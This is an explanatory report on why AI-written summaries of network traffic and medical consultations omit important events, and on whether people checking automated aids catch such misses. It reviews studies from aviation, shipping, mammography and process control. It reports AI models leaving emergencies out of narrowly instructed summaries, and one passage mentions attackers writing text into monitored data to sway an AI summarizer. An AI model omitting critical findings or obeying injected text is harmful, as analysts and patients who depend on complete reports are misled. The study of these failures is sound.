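Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, working from plots with the normal limits drawn on them. It reported every abnormality that lasted 30 minutes or more, although there may have been only a few of these, since all the scores on that measure are multiples of 20 percent. Because Gemini was the only model to receive plots and is far more capable than the small Llama and Gemma models, the experiment can't separate the effect of the plots from the effect of the model.

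Cadet and colleagues' results suggest that a model may omit an event because no intrusion detection system flagged it. They simulated an attack on Active Directory, the software that manages accounts on a Windows network, and gave the models all the evidence their queries had extracted. In the busiest five minutes, the attacker took 11 steps. Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3 listed all 11, Llama 3.1 70B nine, GPT-4o five, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 three each, and GPT-5 mini two. The OpenAI models relied heavily on events that an intrusion detection system had labeled as alarms and neglected unlabeled evidence, such as requests for security certificates. The three BACnet writes set off no alarm, so a model that relies this heavily on alarms would probably omit them too.

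A model may also fail to recognize an attack from packets alone. *NetAgent* (2026) lists misidentified attacks among the problems of applying language models directly to captures. It explains that models learn about attacks from descriptions in ordinary language, while a capture contains only bytes and traffic statistics. An attacker may also influence a summary by writing text into the monitored data. *Agent-Native Telemetry* (2026) notes this risk for AI agents that read such data.

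In a counterexample from control traffic, Kong and colleagues had GPT-4o label every Modbus message separately, with a description of warning signs in its instructions, and it caught the great majority of the critical messages. GPT-4o could not skip a message because each one required an answer. A model that summarizes 100,000 packets in three paragraphs has to leave out nearly all of them and select which ones to mention.

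### Narrow instructions

A model can also omit an event that it would have reported if asked a broader question. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, tested this with 64 short descriptions of chest scans. Each mentioned a nodule (a small spot in the lung) and explicitly stated an unrelated emergency, such as a life-threatening form of collapsed lung.

When told to report all clinically significant findings, the models mentioned the emergency in about 100 percent of cases. When told to provide a detailed work-up of the nodule, GPT-4o mentioned the emergency in 8 percent of cases, GPT-4o mini in 9 percent, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 48 percent and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 53 percent. When told to report only the nodule, no model mentioned the emergency.

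A model that describes only the nodule is doing what it was told. Shin accepts this objection but replies that people miss things for the same reason. In a well-known psychology experiment, people counting basketball passes in a video often failed to see a person in a gorilla suit walk through the game. The request to "provide a detailed work-up of the nodule" is also an ordinary one that does not forbid the model from mentioning an emergency, and whoever wrote it would presumably have wanted to know about a collapsed lung.

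The same thing could easily happen in a SOC. Suppose the standing instruction for the night summary is "Report device outages and communication errors". The three writes in the example caused neither, since the ventilation controller accepted them all. A summary that omitted the writes would fully comply with the instruction.

Shin found a weaker effect in 36 driving scenarios, where the hazards were more conspicuous. The effect may not be as weak in BACnet traffic, where a dangerous write looks much like a harmless one.

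Brevity may be part of the cause. In a further test with 24 of the radiology scenarios, answers to a single narrow question averaged 189 characters, compared with 1,770 for the open instruction, and almost none of these short answers mentioned the emergency. As Shin added more questions about the nodule, the answers grew longer. Claude Haiku 4.5 then mentioned the emergency again in up to 88 percent of cases, but the OpenAI models never did. Shin did not limit length directly, so this is only a hint that asking for a very short summary could have the same effect.

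More recent models differ widely. Shin ran the same 24 scenarios on three flagship models in June 2026. Under the two narrow instructions, Claude Opus 4.8 still mentioned the emergency in 83 to 96 percent of cases. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 0 to 9 percent, and GPT-5 never did, although it returned so many empty answers that only nine cases remained for the nodule work-up. A SOC therefore can't assume that a stronger model will report what the instruction doesn't ask for, and would have to test the specific model and instruction together.

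Shin also tested whether a second model could catch what the first left out. GPT-4o mini wrote a narrow report on each of the 24 scenarios and missed the emergency every time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then checked each report against the original description for missing critical findings. It caught all 24 omissions, and raised three false alerts on 24 similar scenarios with no emergency.

This result is promising for short texts, but the second model succeeded because it could read the full original. If a program had already cut off the BACnet capture at 10:20 p.m., a second model reading the same shortened data would also miss the writes.

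The form of a request, as well as its subject, affects what the summary omits. In the Active Directory test, Cadet and colleagues first asked for a narrative of the attack, then for a list of every separate step with its time. With the list request, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3 reached an event recall of 96 percent. A narrative can merge several events into one sentence or skip one that doesn't fit the story, while a list with times makes gaps easier to see.

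### Reassuring general statements

Sometimes a summary omits an event but includes a sentence that seems to account for it. For the example shift, that sentence might be "The controller polled the ventilation system throughout the night and received normal replies." This is true, but an analyst who wondered about the ventilation would probably take it as an answer. If the summary hadn't mentioned ventilation, the question might have stayed open.

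Besides event recall, Shukla and colleagues measured coverage, the share of available measurement types that a summary mentions. When given statistics to summarize, Llama 3.2 3B mentioned 99 percent of the measurement types but reported only 19 percent of the abnormalities. Checking only that a summary included a line on each system would not have revealed these omissions.

A general statement can also be false, such as "All set points remained within their usual range," which contradicts the three writes. A careful faithfulness check should catch that error. The true sentence about polling is harder to deal with because it would pass any such check.

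Some summaries mention an event but omit its importance. In one medical consultation, a doctor told a patient that sudden weight gain would be a warning sign and that they should get in touch urgently if it happened. The AI-written note mentioned the weight gain but put it with the instructions for booking a routine appointment. The equivalent for BACnet traffic would be "several ventilation settings changed before the morning start-up", which sounds like part of the normal schedule.

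### Omissions in deployed medical scribes

That note came from a commercial AI scribe, a program that drafts a doctor's notes from a consultation. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) examined 565 notes that three such products had written about the same 142 recorded or scripted consultations. The products had no access to patient records. The researchers do not name the products and could not obtain their version numbers, so readers can't tell which language models wrote the notes.

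Claude Opus 5 searched the notes for possible errors. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 then tried to refute each one that seemed important, and GPT-5.4 settled their disagreements. This process confirmed 618 errors, and 31.3 percent of the notes contained at least one. Two clinicians checked separate samples and agreed with 32 of the 33 confirmed errors they saw in total.

Omissions made up 23.1 percent of the errors and appeared in 15.4 percent of the notes. In one case, the doctor asked about allergies and the patient answered, but the note recorded a prescription and no allergy information. One product repeatedly left out the doctor's diagnosis but kept the advice based on it. This happened in both note formats the researchers tried and never with the other two products, which suggests that the product's design was responsible rather than the difficulty of the conversations.

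Other audits of medical scribes have found that omissions account for 54 to 86 percent of errors, a far higher share than Fox and colleagues found. Lin, Welch and colleagues, who have built an automatic omission detector, also describe omissions as the most common failure in AI summaries of patient records (*OmitEHR*, 2026).

Fox and colleagues argue that much of this disagreement could come from the reviewers' standards. For about a fifth of their notes, they had one model review the same possible errors under a strict instruction and a lenient one. The model confirmed 9.3 percent of the possible errors under the strict instruction and 79.0 percent under the lenient one. The share of these notes with a confirmed error rose from 28 to 97 percent.

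Any figure for event recall on BACnet traffic would have the same problem. The summary that leaves out the writes scores 0.75 if reviewers count all four events in the example shift as important. If they count only events that affect people in the building, the writes may be the only event left, and the same summary would then score zero.

A doctor who checks an AI scribe's note took part in the consultation and may remember that the patient mentioned an allergy, but an analyst who reads the night summary has never seen the 100,000 packets and must open the capture to have anything to compare it with.

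## Do people miss events that an automated monitor fails to report?

Psychologists began studying omission errors in the 1990s, as airliner cockpits gained more computers that monitored the instruments and alerted the crew to problems. A pilot who misses a fault that the computer also missed may just have been busy, so a fair test has to compare people with and without the computer.

### The same events with and without an aid

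Skitka, Mosier and Burdick made this comparison with a simulated flight task in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, describes the experiment in detail.

Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes on a desktop computer. Their main job was to use a joystick to keep a symbol lined up with a moving target, which took steady attention. Meanwhile, they had to press a button whenever the aircraft passed a waypoint on a map or a gauge moved into its red zone. A gauge stayed in the red for only ten seconds, so a student who looked away for too long lost the chance to respond.

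Half the students also had an automated monitoring aid, a panel that announced events and told them which button to press. The researchers warned these students that the aid could miss events or give wrong instructions, and that the gauges and map were always right. The eight flights contained 100 events. The aid handled 88 correctly, gave a wrong instruction on six and failed to announce another six. The other students faced the same events without an aid.

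| Events | Number | Students with the aid | Students without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid failed to announce the event | 6 | noticed 3.56 (59%) | noticed 5.82 (97%) |
| Aid was correct | 88 | 83.03 right (94%) | 71.85 right (82%) |
| All events | 100 | 88.67 right | 83.68 right |

On the six unannounced events, students with the aid made an average of 2.44 omission errors, against 0.18 for students without it. (The report also gives the aided group's accuracy on these events as 65 percent, but 2.44 errors out of six works out to 59 percent.) Any response to these six events, even pressing the wrong button, counted as noticing them. The other 88 required a correct response, which is probably why the unaided students scored lower on them.

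Ordinary inattention can't explain the difference, because both groups had the same gauges, the same ten seconds and the same joystick task. The students also didn't think the aid was perfect. On average they guessed that it announced 81 percent of events, when it actually announced 94 percent. They steered no better than the unaided group, so there is no sign that they neglected the gauges to concentrate on the joystick. Students who said the aid let them offload responsibility for the gauges and waypoints made more omission errors, with a moderate correlation of 0.44. But they were asked about this after the flights, and some may have been explaining their own mistakes.

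Students who used the aid still got about five more events right overall. They got about 11 more of the 88 ordinary events right, which more than made up for their omission errors and for following an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. The abstract of the 1999 article reports that the unaided students performed better, which is true of the events the aid missed but not of the total.

This favorable balance depended on the aid rarely failing. In the tests on home health sensors, language models that received statistics left out well over half of the abnormalities. An aid that omitted this much would make far fewer correct announcements to offset its omissions, although people might also learn to rely on it less.

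### Pilots, crews and training

Students working for course credit may be less careful than professionals. A year earlier, in *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had studied pilots of airliners with computerized cockpits. The pilots flew simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed, and they too made both omission and commission errors, so experience did not remove the problem. The later student experiment added a comparison with unaided people, which the earlier research had taken for granted.

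Mosier and colleagues also tested whether accountability would help. Making some pilots answerable for their performance had no significant effect, but pilots who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation were more likely to double-check it and made fewer errors. The researchers found this pattern only after the experiment, and it may just reflect that careful pilots both feel responsible and check their instruments. It doesn't show that managers could make people more careful by reminding them of their duties.

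When the pilots described how they had reached their decisions, they tended to remember seeing cues that they expected but that had not been there. Analysts who are surveyed may also report, sincerely but wrongly, that they checked the packets.

Skitka and colleagues' *Automation bias and errors* (2000) tested whether adding a second person or improving training, two remedies a SOC might try, would help people catch what the aid missed. The study used the same flight task with 144 students, 48 of them working alone and the rest in pairs. In each pair, one student flew while the other watched for events and did multiplication problems to simulate a co-pilot's other duties. The aid again missed six events and gave six wrong instructions.

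Each student received one of three kinds of training. One group learned that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges and map, and a second group learned that they had to. A third group learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Half the students also saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction.

Training about the errors reduced commission errors from an average of 3.84 to 2.59 out of six. Ordering students to verify and reminding them on screen had no significant effect. Nothing the researchers tried significantly reduced omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six, and pairs did no better than individuals. With groups of this size, the experiment could have failed to detect a benefit of about half an error per student, but it would have detected a large one.

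A plausible reason why training worked on one error and not the other is that a wrong instruction appears at a particular moment, and a trained student knows to compare it with the gauge. An event the aid misses produces no such moment, so the student would have to keep scanning every gauge throughout the flight. The reminder had the same limit because it appeared only beside an instruction. By the same reasoning, an analyst who learns to check each statement in a summary would get better at finding false statements, but that habit would not lead the analyst to the three ventilation writes the summary never mentions.

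### Constant and variable reliability

How an aid's failures are spread over time also affects whether people notice what it misses. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people steer a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel over four half-hour sessions while an automated system monitored for malfunctions. The share of malfunctions the system detected stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and alternated between high and low every ten minutes for the others.

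After about 20 minutes, people whose system had constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting the malfunctions it missed. This group included people whose system was consistently unreliable, so high reliability alone can't explain the result. The researchers attributed it to complacency, which means checking an automated system less than its reliability and the stakes warrant. Later researchers have questioned whether missed events are enough to prove complacency.

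In a further experiment, people did not have to steer or manage fuel. With monitoring as their only task, they detected the failures very efficiently, regardless of how the system behaved. The effect therefore seems to occur only when people have other work competing for their attention, and tier 1 analysts have a lot of other work.

A summarizing tool probably looks like the constant system to the analyst, even if the quality of its summaries varies. It produces similar paragraphs every morning, and when they leave out something important, the analyst will usually not find out and so has no reason to become more watchful.

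### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

Errors in these experiments lasted seconds, but in working conditions they can last much longer. On June 10, 1995, the cruise ship Royal Majesty, sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people on board, ran onto a shoal about 10 miles east of Nantucket Island. The ship was about 17 miles from where its officers believed it was. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

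The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) traces the ship's navigation error to its GPS antenna cable, which came loose 52 minutes into the voyage. The receiver then switched to dead reckoning, which estimates position from speed and heading without correcting for wind or current. The only signs were a one-second series of chirps and two small abbreviations on the receiver's screen, which was in the chart room behind the main console. The autopilot wasn't programmed to detect the change, so the map on the main display kept showing the ship on its planned track. Wind and sea pushed the ship west, and nobody noticed for roughly 34 hours.

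The officers apparently relied on an alarm that was supposed to sound when the position data became unreliable. The alarm compared the GPS position with the autopilot's own estimate. Once the cable had come loose, the receiver and the autopilot both calculated the position from the same speed and heading data, so their results matched and the alarm stayed silent.

Every hour the officer on watch plotted the ship's position by hand on a paper chart as a check, but took the coordinates from the faulty receiver. A separate radio navigation system on board, Loran-C, showed the correct position at the site of the grounding, and the NTSB concluded that nobody had been deliberately comparing its readings with the receiver's. An analyst could make the same mistake by checking a summary with a follow-up question to the same tool, which may be using the same incomplete data.

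On the last evening, the officers also had evidence from outside the automation. A buoy they should have passed never appeared, and lookouts reported red lights where there should have been none, then blue and white water ahead. The second officer took no action. He told the captain that he had seen the buoy, and later explained that he had "checked the GPS and was on track".

The NTSB lists the officers' overreliance on automation as one of several causes, along with poor training, flaws in the equipment's design and the second officer's failure to act on the lookouts' reports. A single accident can't show how the same officers would have done without the automation, whereas the student experiment could compare performance with and without it. The ship's display also showed a false position, in addition to failing to raise an alarm. That makes it more like a summary that wrongly states that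 all set points stayed within their usual range than one that only omits a write.

### Unmarked mammograms

In breast screening, specialists can treat the absence of a software alert as evidence that a patient is healthy. They examine X-ray images (mammograms) and decide which patients to recall for more tests. Computer-aided detection software marks areas that might be cancer so that specialists do not overlook them. The absence of a mark is not supposed to count as a sign of health.

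In *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009) draw on their own study of such software. Earlier research had found that it helped on average or made no difference, but their analysis showed that it reduced errors by some specialists on some images and increased errors by others. A trial of summaries in a SOC could also hide an increase in some analysts' errors if it reported only the average across analysts.

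They propose several ways in which the software can lead a specialist to miss a cancer. One is that specialists learn from experience that unmarked images rarely contain cancer, so they may search those images less thoroughly. This inference is reasonable, and it is right more often when the software is better, but it fails on the cancers that the software missed.

The specialist may also begin to require stronger evidence. A faint, ambiguous spot might be enough for the specialist to recall the patient without the software, but with it the specialist may wait to see whether the software marks the spot, and dismiss it if not. A longer search would not have helped, because the specialist had already found the spot. In a SOC, an analyst might notice the three ventilation writes in a log, find them slightly odd, and ignore them because the night's summary describes everything as routine.

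False marks also take time to dismiss, which leaves the specialist less time for the rest of the image. If obviously false marks surround a correct one, the specialist may dismiss them all and miss a cancer that the software had found.

Specialists can make many of these errors without trusting the software too much. Alberdi and colleagues found that the harmful effects could occur even when users said they mistrusted it, and they reject complacency as the explanation for their results. Their study suggested that people rely on the software in the most difficult cases, where they have little other information, even if they consider it unreliable. For an analyst new to BACnet, most packets may be difficult in this way. This explanation is partly conjecture, though. Alberdi and colleagues call their list of mechanisms incomplete and do not estimate how much each contributes.

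### From single alerts to a written summary

None of these studies used a written summary. The aids in the student and mammography studies pointed to individual events or areas. A tool that describes a whole night's traffic in prose could have a stronger or weaker effect on people.

The main reason to expect a stronger effect is that a summary seems to cover everything. When the students' aid missed a gauge, its panel had no announcement, but a summary that omits the three writes may still include a reassuring sentence about ventilation. The map on the Royal Majesty had a similar effect. The NTSB concluded that the officers were for all practical purposes "sailing the map display" and disregarding what the lookouts could see.

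Checking is also harder for the analyst, who has to open another program, search 100,000 packets and recognize three well-formed commands as suspicious. The students could check the aid by glancing at gauges on the same screen, and a needle in a red zone needed no interpretation. Students with the aid still missed about four in ten of the events it didn't announce.

It is harder, too, for the analyst to judge how much the absence of an event from the summary means. Suppose that something important happens on one night in 20, and that the summary never reports an event that did not occur. If summaries mention 75 percent of these events, the chance that an uneventful summary hides one is:

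(0.05 × 0.25) ÷ (0.05 × 0.25 + 0.95) = 1.3 percent

The summary has cut the risk from 5 percent to 1.3 percent, and an analyst with many other tasks might sensibly move on. If summaries mention only 20 percent of the events, the same calculation gives 4.0 percent, so the analyst has learned almost nothing, yet the two summaries would look the same on the screen. A specialist may eventually learn how often the detection software misses a cancer, because some patients turn out to be ill, but an analyst may never get that feedback, because people may not trace a morning of stale air back to the packets.

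Other differences should weaken the effect, and the largest is how well people do without help. The unaided students noticed 97 percent of the critical events, so the aid could lower performance a great deal. An analyst facing 100,000 packets without a summary might find very few of the important ones. If unaided analysts would find ten of 100 important writes, a summary that omitted all 100 could cause at most ten additional misses, because the analysts would have missed the other 90 anyway. The effect could be much larger for analysts who have good search queries or know the building well, since they would find more without a summary.

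A summary can also lead the analyst to an event it leaves out. In the example shift, the summary mentions an unusual burst of Who-Is broadcasts. An analyst who wants to know which device sent them may open the capture, notice an unfamiliar address and find the writes that the summary omitted. The students' aid gave no such clues about the gauges it missed.

Finally, the analyst has more time than the students did. A student had ten seconds to notice a gauge before it returned to normal, while a capture can stay on disk for weeks. The analyst can still find the 5:40 a.m. writes at noon, or after somebody complains about the air, but only by opening the file.

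## Do operators with a decision aid check the raw readings less?

The best laboratory evidence on how often people check the data behind an automated aid comes from process control, where operators have supervised automatic equipment for decades. In one series of experiments, researchers in Berlin logged every reading people opened before accepting an automated diagnosis.

### Monitoring without practice

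Plant designers automate the tasks they can specify and leave the operator the rest, which is mostly to watch the automation and take over when it fails. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that people are bad at this kind of watching, and that automation takes away the practice they need to do either job well.

Vigilance experiments showed that when very little happens on a display, even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on it for more than about half an hour. Plants therefore rely on alarms, but someone has to notice when the alarm system itself is faulty, and operators will not watch it closely if it has worked acceptably for a long time. One traditional remedy was to make operators keep a written log of the readings, but Bainbridge remarks that "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are".

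Loss of practice causes problems more slowly. Operators learn how a process behaves by controlling it and seeing the results, and they forget knowledge they rarely use. Bainbridge reports a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. Operators also need to know what the process is doing now. Those who ran plants by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but someone who has to step in suddenly lacks that knowledge.

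A SOC analyst who has read BACnet captures for years knows that the controller sends a burst of writes in the early evening, and would find three writes at 5:40 a.m. odd. A newcomer who has only read summaries might open the capture and not recognize the same three writes as unusual.

Bainbridge's paper bases its argument on other people's research and reports no new experiment. It makes two testable predictions: that people will check reliable automation too little, and that their skills will decline while they use it.

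### The Berlin simulation

The Berlin experiments used AutoCAMS, a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. It automatically keeps oxygen, pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity within set limits until something breaks, such as a valve or a sensor. An alarm then lights up, and an automated aid displays a diagnosis. The participants, engineering students, had to decide whether the diagnosis was right and send a repair order. If the order was wrong, the fault remained and they had to keep controlling the affected part by hand.

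The readings that could confirm or refute the diagnosis were hidden. To see a tank level, a flow rate or a graph of recent values, a student had to click on it, and it disappeared after ten seconds. This let the computer record which readings each student opened. For each fault, the researchers had worked out in advance which readings a person needed to verify the diagnosis. Meanwhile, the students had to write down the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon whenever it appeared.

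This experiment is the closest laboratory match to an analyst who has a summary on screen and the captured traffic saved on disk. The students' task was much easier, though, because they could check the raw readings with a few clicks and had spent hours learning what every possible fault looked like.

The experiments compare the readings that students opened with the readings they needed. The results therefore show whether people with an aid check enough, but not whether they check less than people without one. That comparison would be hard to interpret because people without an aid have no diagnosis to verify.

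### Checking when the aid is silent

An analyst whose summary omits an event is in a similar position to an operator whose aid reports nothing. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) measured what people do in that situation. They tested 24 students, one of whom they later excluded for not following the procedure. They told all the students that the aid could fail. During training, the aid did not announce two of the ten faults for half the students and worked perfectly for the rest.

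The test lasted 100 minutes and included 14 faults. The aid handled 11 correctly, failed to announce the tenth and thirteenth, and misdiagnosed the last.

| | Experienced missed faults in training | Only warned about them |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute before an alarm | 19.1 | 14.4 |
| Missed the first unannounced fault | 18% | 80% |
| Missed the second unannounced fault | 18% | 22% |
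| Relevant readings opened to check a diagnosis | about 60% | about 60% |

The students who had only been told that the aid might fail opened about a quarter fewer readings than the other students while it was reporting no faults, and most of them missed the first fault it failed to report. After that experience, they did almost as well as the others on the second missed fault.

These percentages come from only about ten people per group. The evidence that low checking caused the omission errors is also incomplete. Bahner and colleagues found no significant difference in how much checking was done by students who missed the first unannounced fault and those who noticed it, but with so few people, the experiment could easily have failed to detect a real difference.

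Experience with missed faults did not make students check diagnoses more thoroughly. Both groups opened about 60 percent of the relevant readings, and 74 percent of all the students accepted the wrong diagnosis at the end. Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in the same laboratory that found the reverse pattern. Students who met wrong diagnoses in training later checked diagnoses more thoroughly, but they did not look at the readings more often while the aid was silent.

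People seem to judge an aid's alarms and its diagnoses separately, even when both come from the same device. Bahner and colleagues think this is good in principle, since an aid may well be better at one than the other. But an analyst in a SOC who finds a false statement in a summary might therefore still not look for omissions.

### Opening the readings and still accepting the wrong diagnosis

In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) tested whether people check less when an aid does more of the task. They divided 56 students into four groups of 14. One group had no aid, the second had an aid that only diagnosed faults, the third had one that also recommended what to do, and the fourth had one that carried out the repair once the student approved it. The aids diagnosed 18 faults correctly over two hours, then misdiagnosed the nineteenth.

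On the ordinary faults the aids were a clear help. Students who had one diagnosed nearly every fault correctly, compared with 91 percent for the group without one. They also checked more than the researchers had expected. On average they opened 93.5 percent of the necessary readings, and this share did not fall over the two hours. What they gradually gave up were readings that were useful but not essential, which Manzey and colleagues regard as a sensible economy. (The 60 percent in the 2008 experiment counts relevant readings, apparently a broader list, so the two figures are not directly comparable.)

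Students checked less when checking took more effort. They completed 97.6 percent of the necessary steps when two readings were enough, but 91.1 percent when they also had to adjust the system and watch how it responded. Those whose aid carried out the repairs were the most likely to skip these adjustments. They took about 21 seconds to send a correct repair order, compared with 28 for the other two aided groups. Searching a capture takes far more work than any check in this experiment, so the drop could be much larger in a SOC.

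When the aid then gave a wrong diagnosis, 18 of the 42 students with an aid accepted it. In the group without an aid, 13 of 14 diagnosed the same fault correctly. The aid therefore led students into an error that most would have avoided without it. Which of the three aids they had made no significant difference.

Of the 18 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that the aid was wrong. The log showed that students who caught the mistake spent longer than usual on each reading, while those who accepted the diagnosis went through the readings at their normal pace.

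Manzey and colleagues ran a second experiment, with 88 students, to find out what had happened. This time they stopped the simulation as soon as a student had responded to the last, wrong diagnosis, and asked what the student had looked at and seen. Eleven students had accepted the diagnosis, and they had arrived at the error by three routes:

- Incomplete checking: six had not opened all the necessary readings.
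- Looking without seeing: four had opened them all but could not correctly report what they showed. Three of these said that the nitrogen flow was normal, as it would have been if the aid were right. It was actually much lower.
- Discounting: one knew that the readings contradicted the aid and accepted its diagnosis anyway, without being able to give a clear reason.

Of the 77 students who rejected the wrong diagnosis, only four could not recall all the readings they had checked, so poor memory alone probably does not explain the other four students, who looked without seeing. But that group is small, and a question asked afterward cannot fully distinguish a student who never took in a reading from one who took it in but later remembered it as fitting the diagnosis.

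If the effect is real, it limits what a SOC can learn from its own records. A log might record that an analyst opened the capture and scrolled past the three ventilation writes, but not whether the analyst compared them with the summary or merely completed a required step, as Bainbridge's operators did with their written logs.

This second experiment also varied whether the students met a wrong diagnosis at the start. Of the 44 who did, two accepted the wrong diagnosis at the end, compared with nine of the 44 who had never seen the aid fail. In the longer sessions, the students with an early failure opened 97.4 percent of the necessary readings, and the others opened 92.0 percent. The early-failure group's trust in the aid slowly recovered as it kept giving correct diagnoses, but they went on checking as carefully as before.

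The first experiment included a small test of Bainbridge's other prediction, about declining skill. In a final session, all the students worked without an aid. Those who had used one diagnosed faults faster than they had at the beginning, so they had not lost that skill after two hours with the aid. Only the group whose aid had carried out the repairs showed a sign of decline, in keeping the oxygen level stable by hand. The experiment lasted only an afternoon, so it provides little evidence about the decline over years that concerned Bainbridge.

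A further experiment in the same laboratory tested 32 students by day and after more than 20 hours awake. The students checked more carefully when they were tired, opening 97 percent of the necessary readings, up from 92 percent by day. One of the 16 students who received a wrong diagnosis while tired accepted it, compared with seven of the 16 who received one by day. However, the tired students responded more slowly on a side task. Night shifts may therefore not make analysts more credulous, although one night awake in a laboratory is different from months of night shifts.

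### Why people withdraw their attention

In 2010, Parasuraman and Manzey proposed a model in which omission errors and most commission errors result from the same process. When several tasks compete for people's limited attention, they shift it away from whatever the automation appears to be handling. They may then miss what the aid fails to announce because they have stopped watching the instruments, or accept wrong advice because they have stopped examining the evidence for it. The model also fits looking without seeing, because a person can look at a number while thinking about something else. It fits deliberate discounting less well, but that accounted for only one of the eleven errors in the 88-student experiment.

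Manzey and colleagues describe how the habit of not checking could develop. Each time the aid is right, a person who didn't check has saved some effort and lost nothing, so they become slightly less likely to check next time. If the aid rarely fails, nothing interrupts this decline. A failure has the opposite effect, and a much larger one.

This would explain why practice alone does not solve the problem. Checking a reliable aid almost never turns up an error, so practice with one teaches people not to check, and experienced people have had the most of this practice. Parasuraman and Manzey found the effect in experts as well as beginners, which agrees with the errors that airline pilots made in the simulated flights. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, which develops a questionnaire to measure the tendency, also reports it in both groups.

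The Berlin results support this account better on the effect of failures than on gradual decline. A single failure clearly changed how people checked, but there was little sign that they gradually checked less as the aid kept being right. Among students who had never seen the aid fail, six of 22 accepted a wrong diagnosis after five correct ones, and three of 22 did after twenty. If repeated success made people careless within a session, the second number should have been higher. The decline may take weeks, as it plausibly would in a SOC, but these experiments were too short to show it.

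These results also can't show how much competing work matters, because every student had the same side tasks. The evidence for that part of the model comes from other experiments, such as the flight simulation in which people caught the automation's failures very efficiently when monitoring was their only task.

### How much checking is enough?

Moray and Inagaki objected in 2000 that researchers were too quick to find complacency. Even someone who divides attention perfectly among several instruments will sometimes be looking elsewhere when an event occurs, so a missed event does not prove carelessness. To establish complacency, researchers would have to show that the person checked less often than an optimal observer would have. If the aid rarely fails and checking takes much time or effort, the optimal observer may not check very often either. Aerossurance's *Complacency* quotes the objection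 that calling the behavior complacent "is to blame the operator for failure to detect signals" when poor design may be at fault.

The night summary shows how this works. Suppose that searching the capture takes half an hour and uncovers a hidden event half the time. In the earlier example, a summary tool that mentions 75 percent of important events leaves a 1.3 percent chance that an uneventful summary hides one. The number of searches per event found is then:

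1 ÷ (0.013 × 0.5) ≈ 154 searches, or 77 hours of work

With a tool that mentions only 20 percent of important events, the chance is 4.0 percent:

1 ÷ (0.040 × 0.5) = 50 searches, or 25 hours of work

Spending 77 hours to find one such event might be worthwhile for a SOC that protects a hospital's operating rooms but not for one that protects an office block, where analysts would be right to leave most captures closed. But without a figure for event recall, the analyst has to guess which of these two calculations applies. An analyst who is neither lazy nor overconfident can still check too little if the tool is worse than it appears.

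*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* tried to calculate how people should divide their attention in a flight simulation with one automated task, by assigning penalties to the different ways they divided it. In that task, the best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was. People with constant, highly reliable automation did worse than others by this standard, which looks like complacency. But their monitoring became more efficient over time, and growing complacency should have made it less efficient.

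The Berlin researchers took up Moray and Inagaki's demand for a standard when they listed the readings that each diagnosis required. Their standard is strict because it counts any incomplete check as a shortfall, regardless of the effort a full check takes. A student who skips one reading after 18 correct diagnoses falls below it, though an optimal observer might have done the same. But the researchers had explicitly told the students to check every diagnosis. The experiments therefore show that people checked less than they were instructed to, but not that this was a bad decision given the effort involved.

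### Is complacency an explanation?

Dekker and Hollnagel raised a more basic objection in *Human factors and folk models* (2004). They argued that "complacency" replaces one vague label with another, such as overconfidence or lack of vigilance, without describing a mechanism. If an investigator infers complacency from an accident and then uses it to explain that accident, the explanation is circular, and no evidence could prove it wrong.

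According to Aerossurance, an aviation consultancy, British investigators who reviewed accidents and incidents involving railway track workers back to 2005 found "complacency and over familiarity" in 75 percent of them. After one near miss in 2015, the whole team agreed that they had been complacent, but that word adds little to the explanation for their decision. They had walked back along the line earlier that day while trains were running, nothing had happened, and they assumed that they could do it again after lunch.

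*The ironies of human factors* (2025), which starts from Bainbridge's paper, objects to treating variation in human behavior as a defect to remove. It argues that few of the usual safety measures would work without that variation. An analyst who opens a capture on a hunch, when no procedure requires it, departs from routine as much as one who skips a required check.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied to this line of criticism in 2008, mainly defending related concepts such as trust in automation and situation awareness (a person's grasp of what is going on). They argued that such concepts are scientific if researchers can measure them separately from the performance they are supposed to explain, and that many experiments had done so.

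The Berlin logs partly meet that test. In the 2008 experiment, students who later accepted the aid's wrong diagnosis had opened 49 percent of the relevant readings on the first nine faults, while those who rejected it had opened 89 percent. The researchers recorded this difference before the aid made its mistake, so the reasoning is not circular. But in the 56-student experiment, those who accepted the wrong diagnosis had opened about as many of the necessary readings as those who rejected it, so low checking sometimes predicts errors but does not account for all of them.

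The critics are still right that investigators often use "complacency" to relabel a miss without explaining it. If a SOC blames complacency when an analyst misses the three ventilation writes, it still doesn't know why the analyst missed them. To learn more, it would need to know how often its analysts open captures on ordinary nights, how long they spend on them, and how often a search would have found something.

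## Do readers of AI-written text go back to the source?

The Berlin students had instructions to check every diagnosis, but people who read AI-written answers and summaries at home or at work mostly decide for themselves whether to check. Several recent studies have recorded what they do. People report more checking in surveys than researchers observe.

### What people say they do

Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 US adults in May 2025 for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*. Seventy percent said generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. About three quarters of those who answered a question about checking said they check its output at least some of the time, for example by comparing it with other websites.

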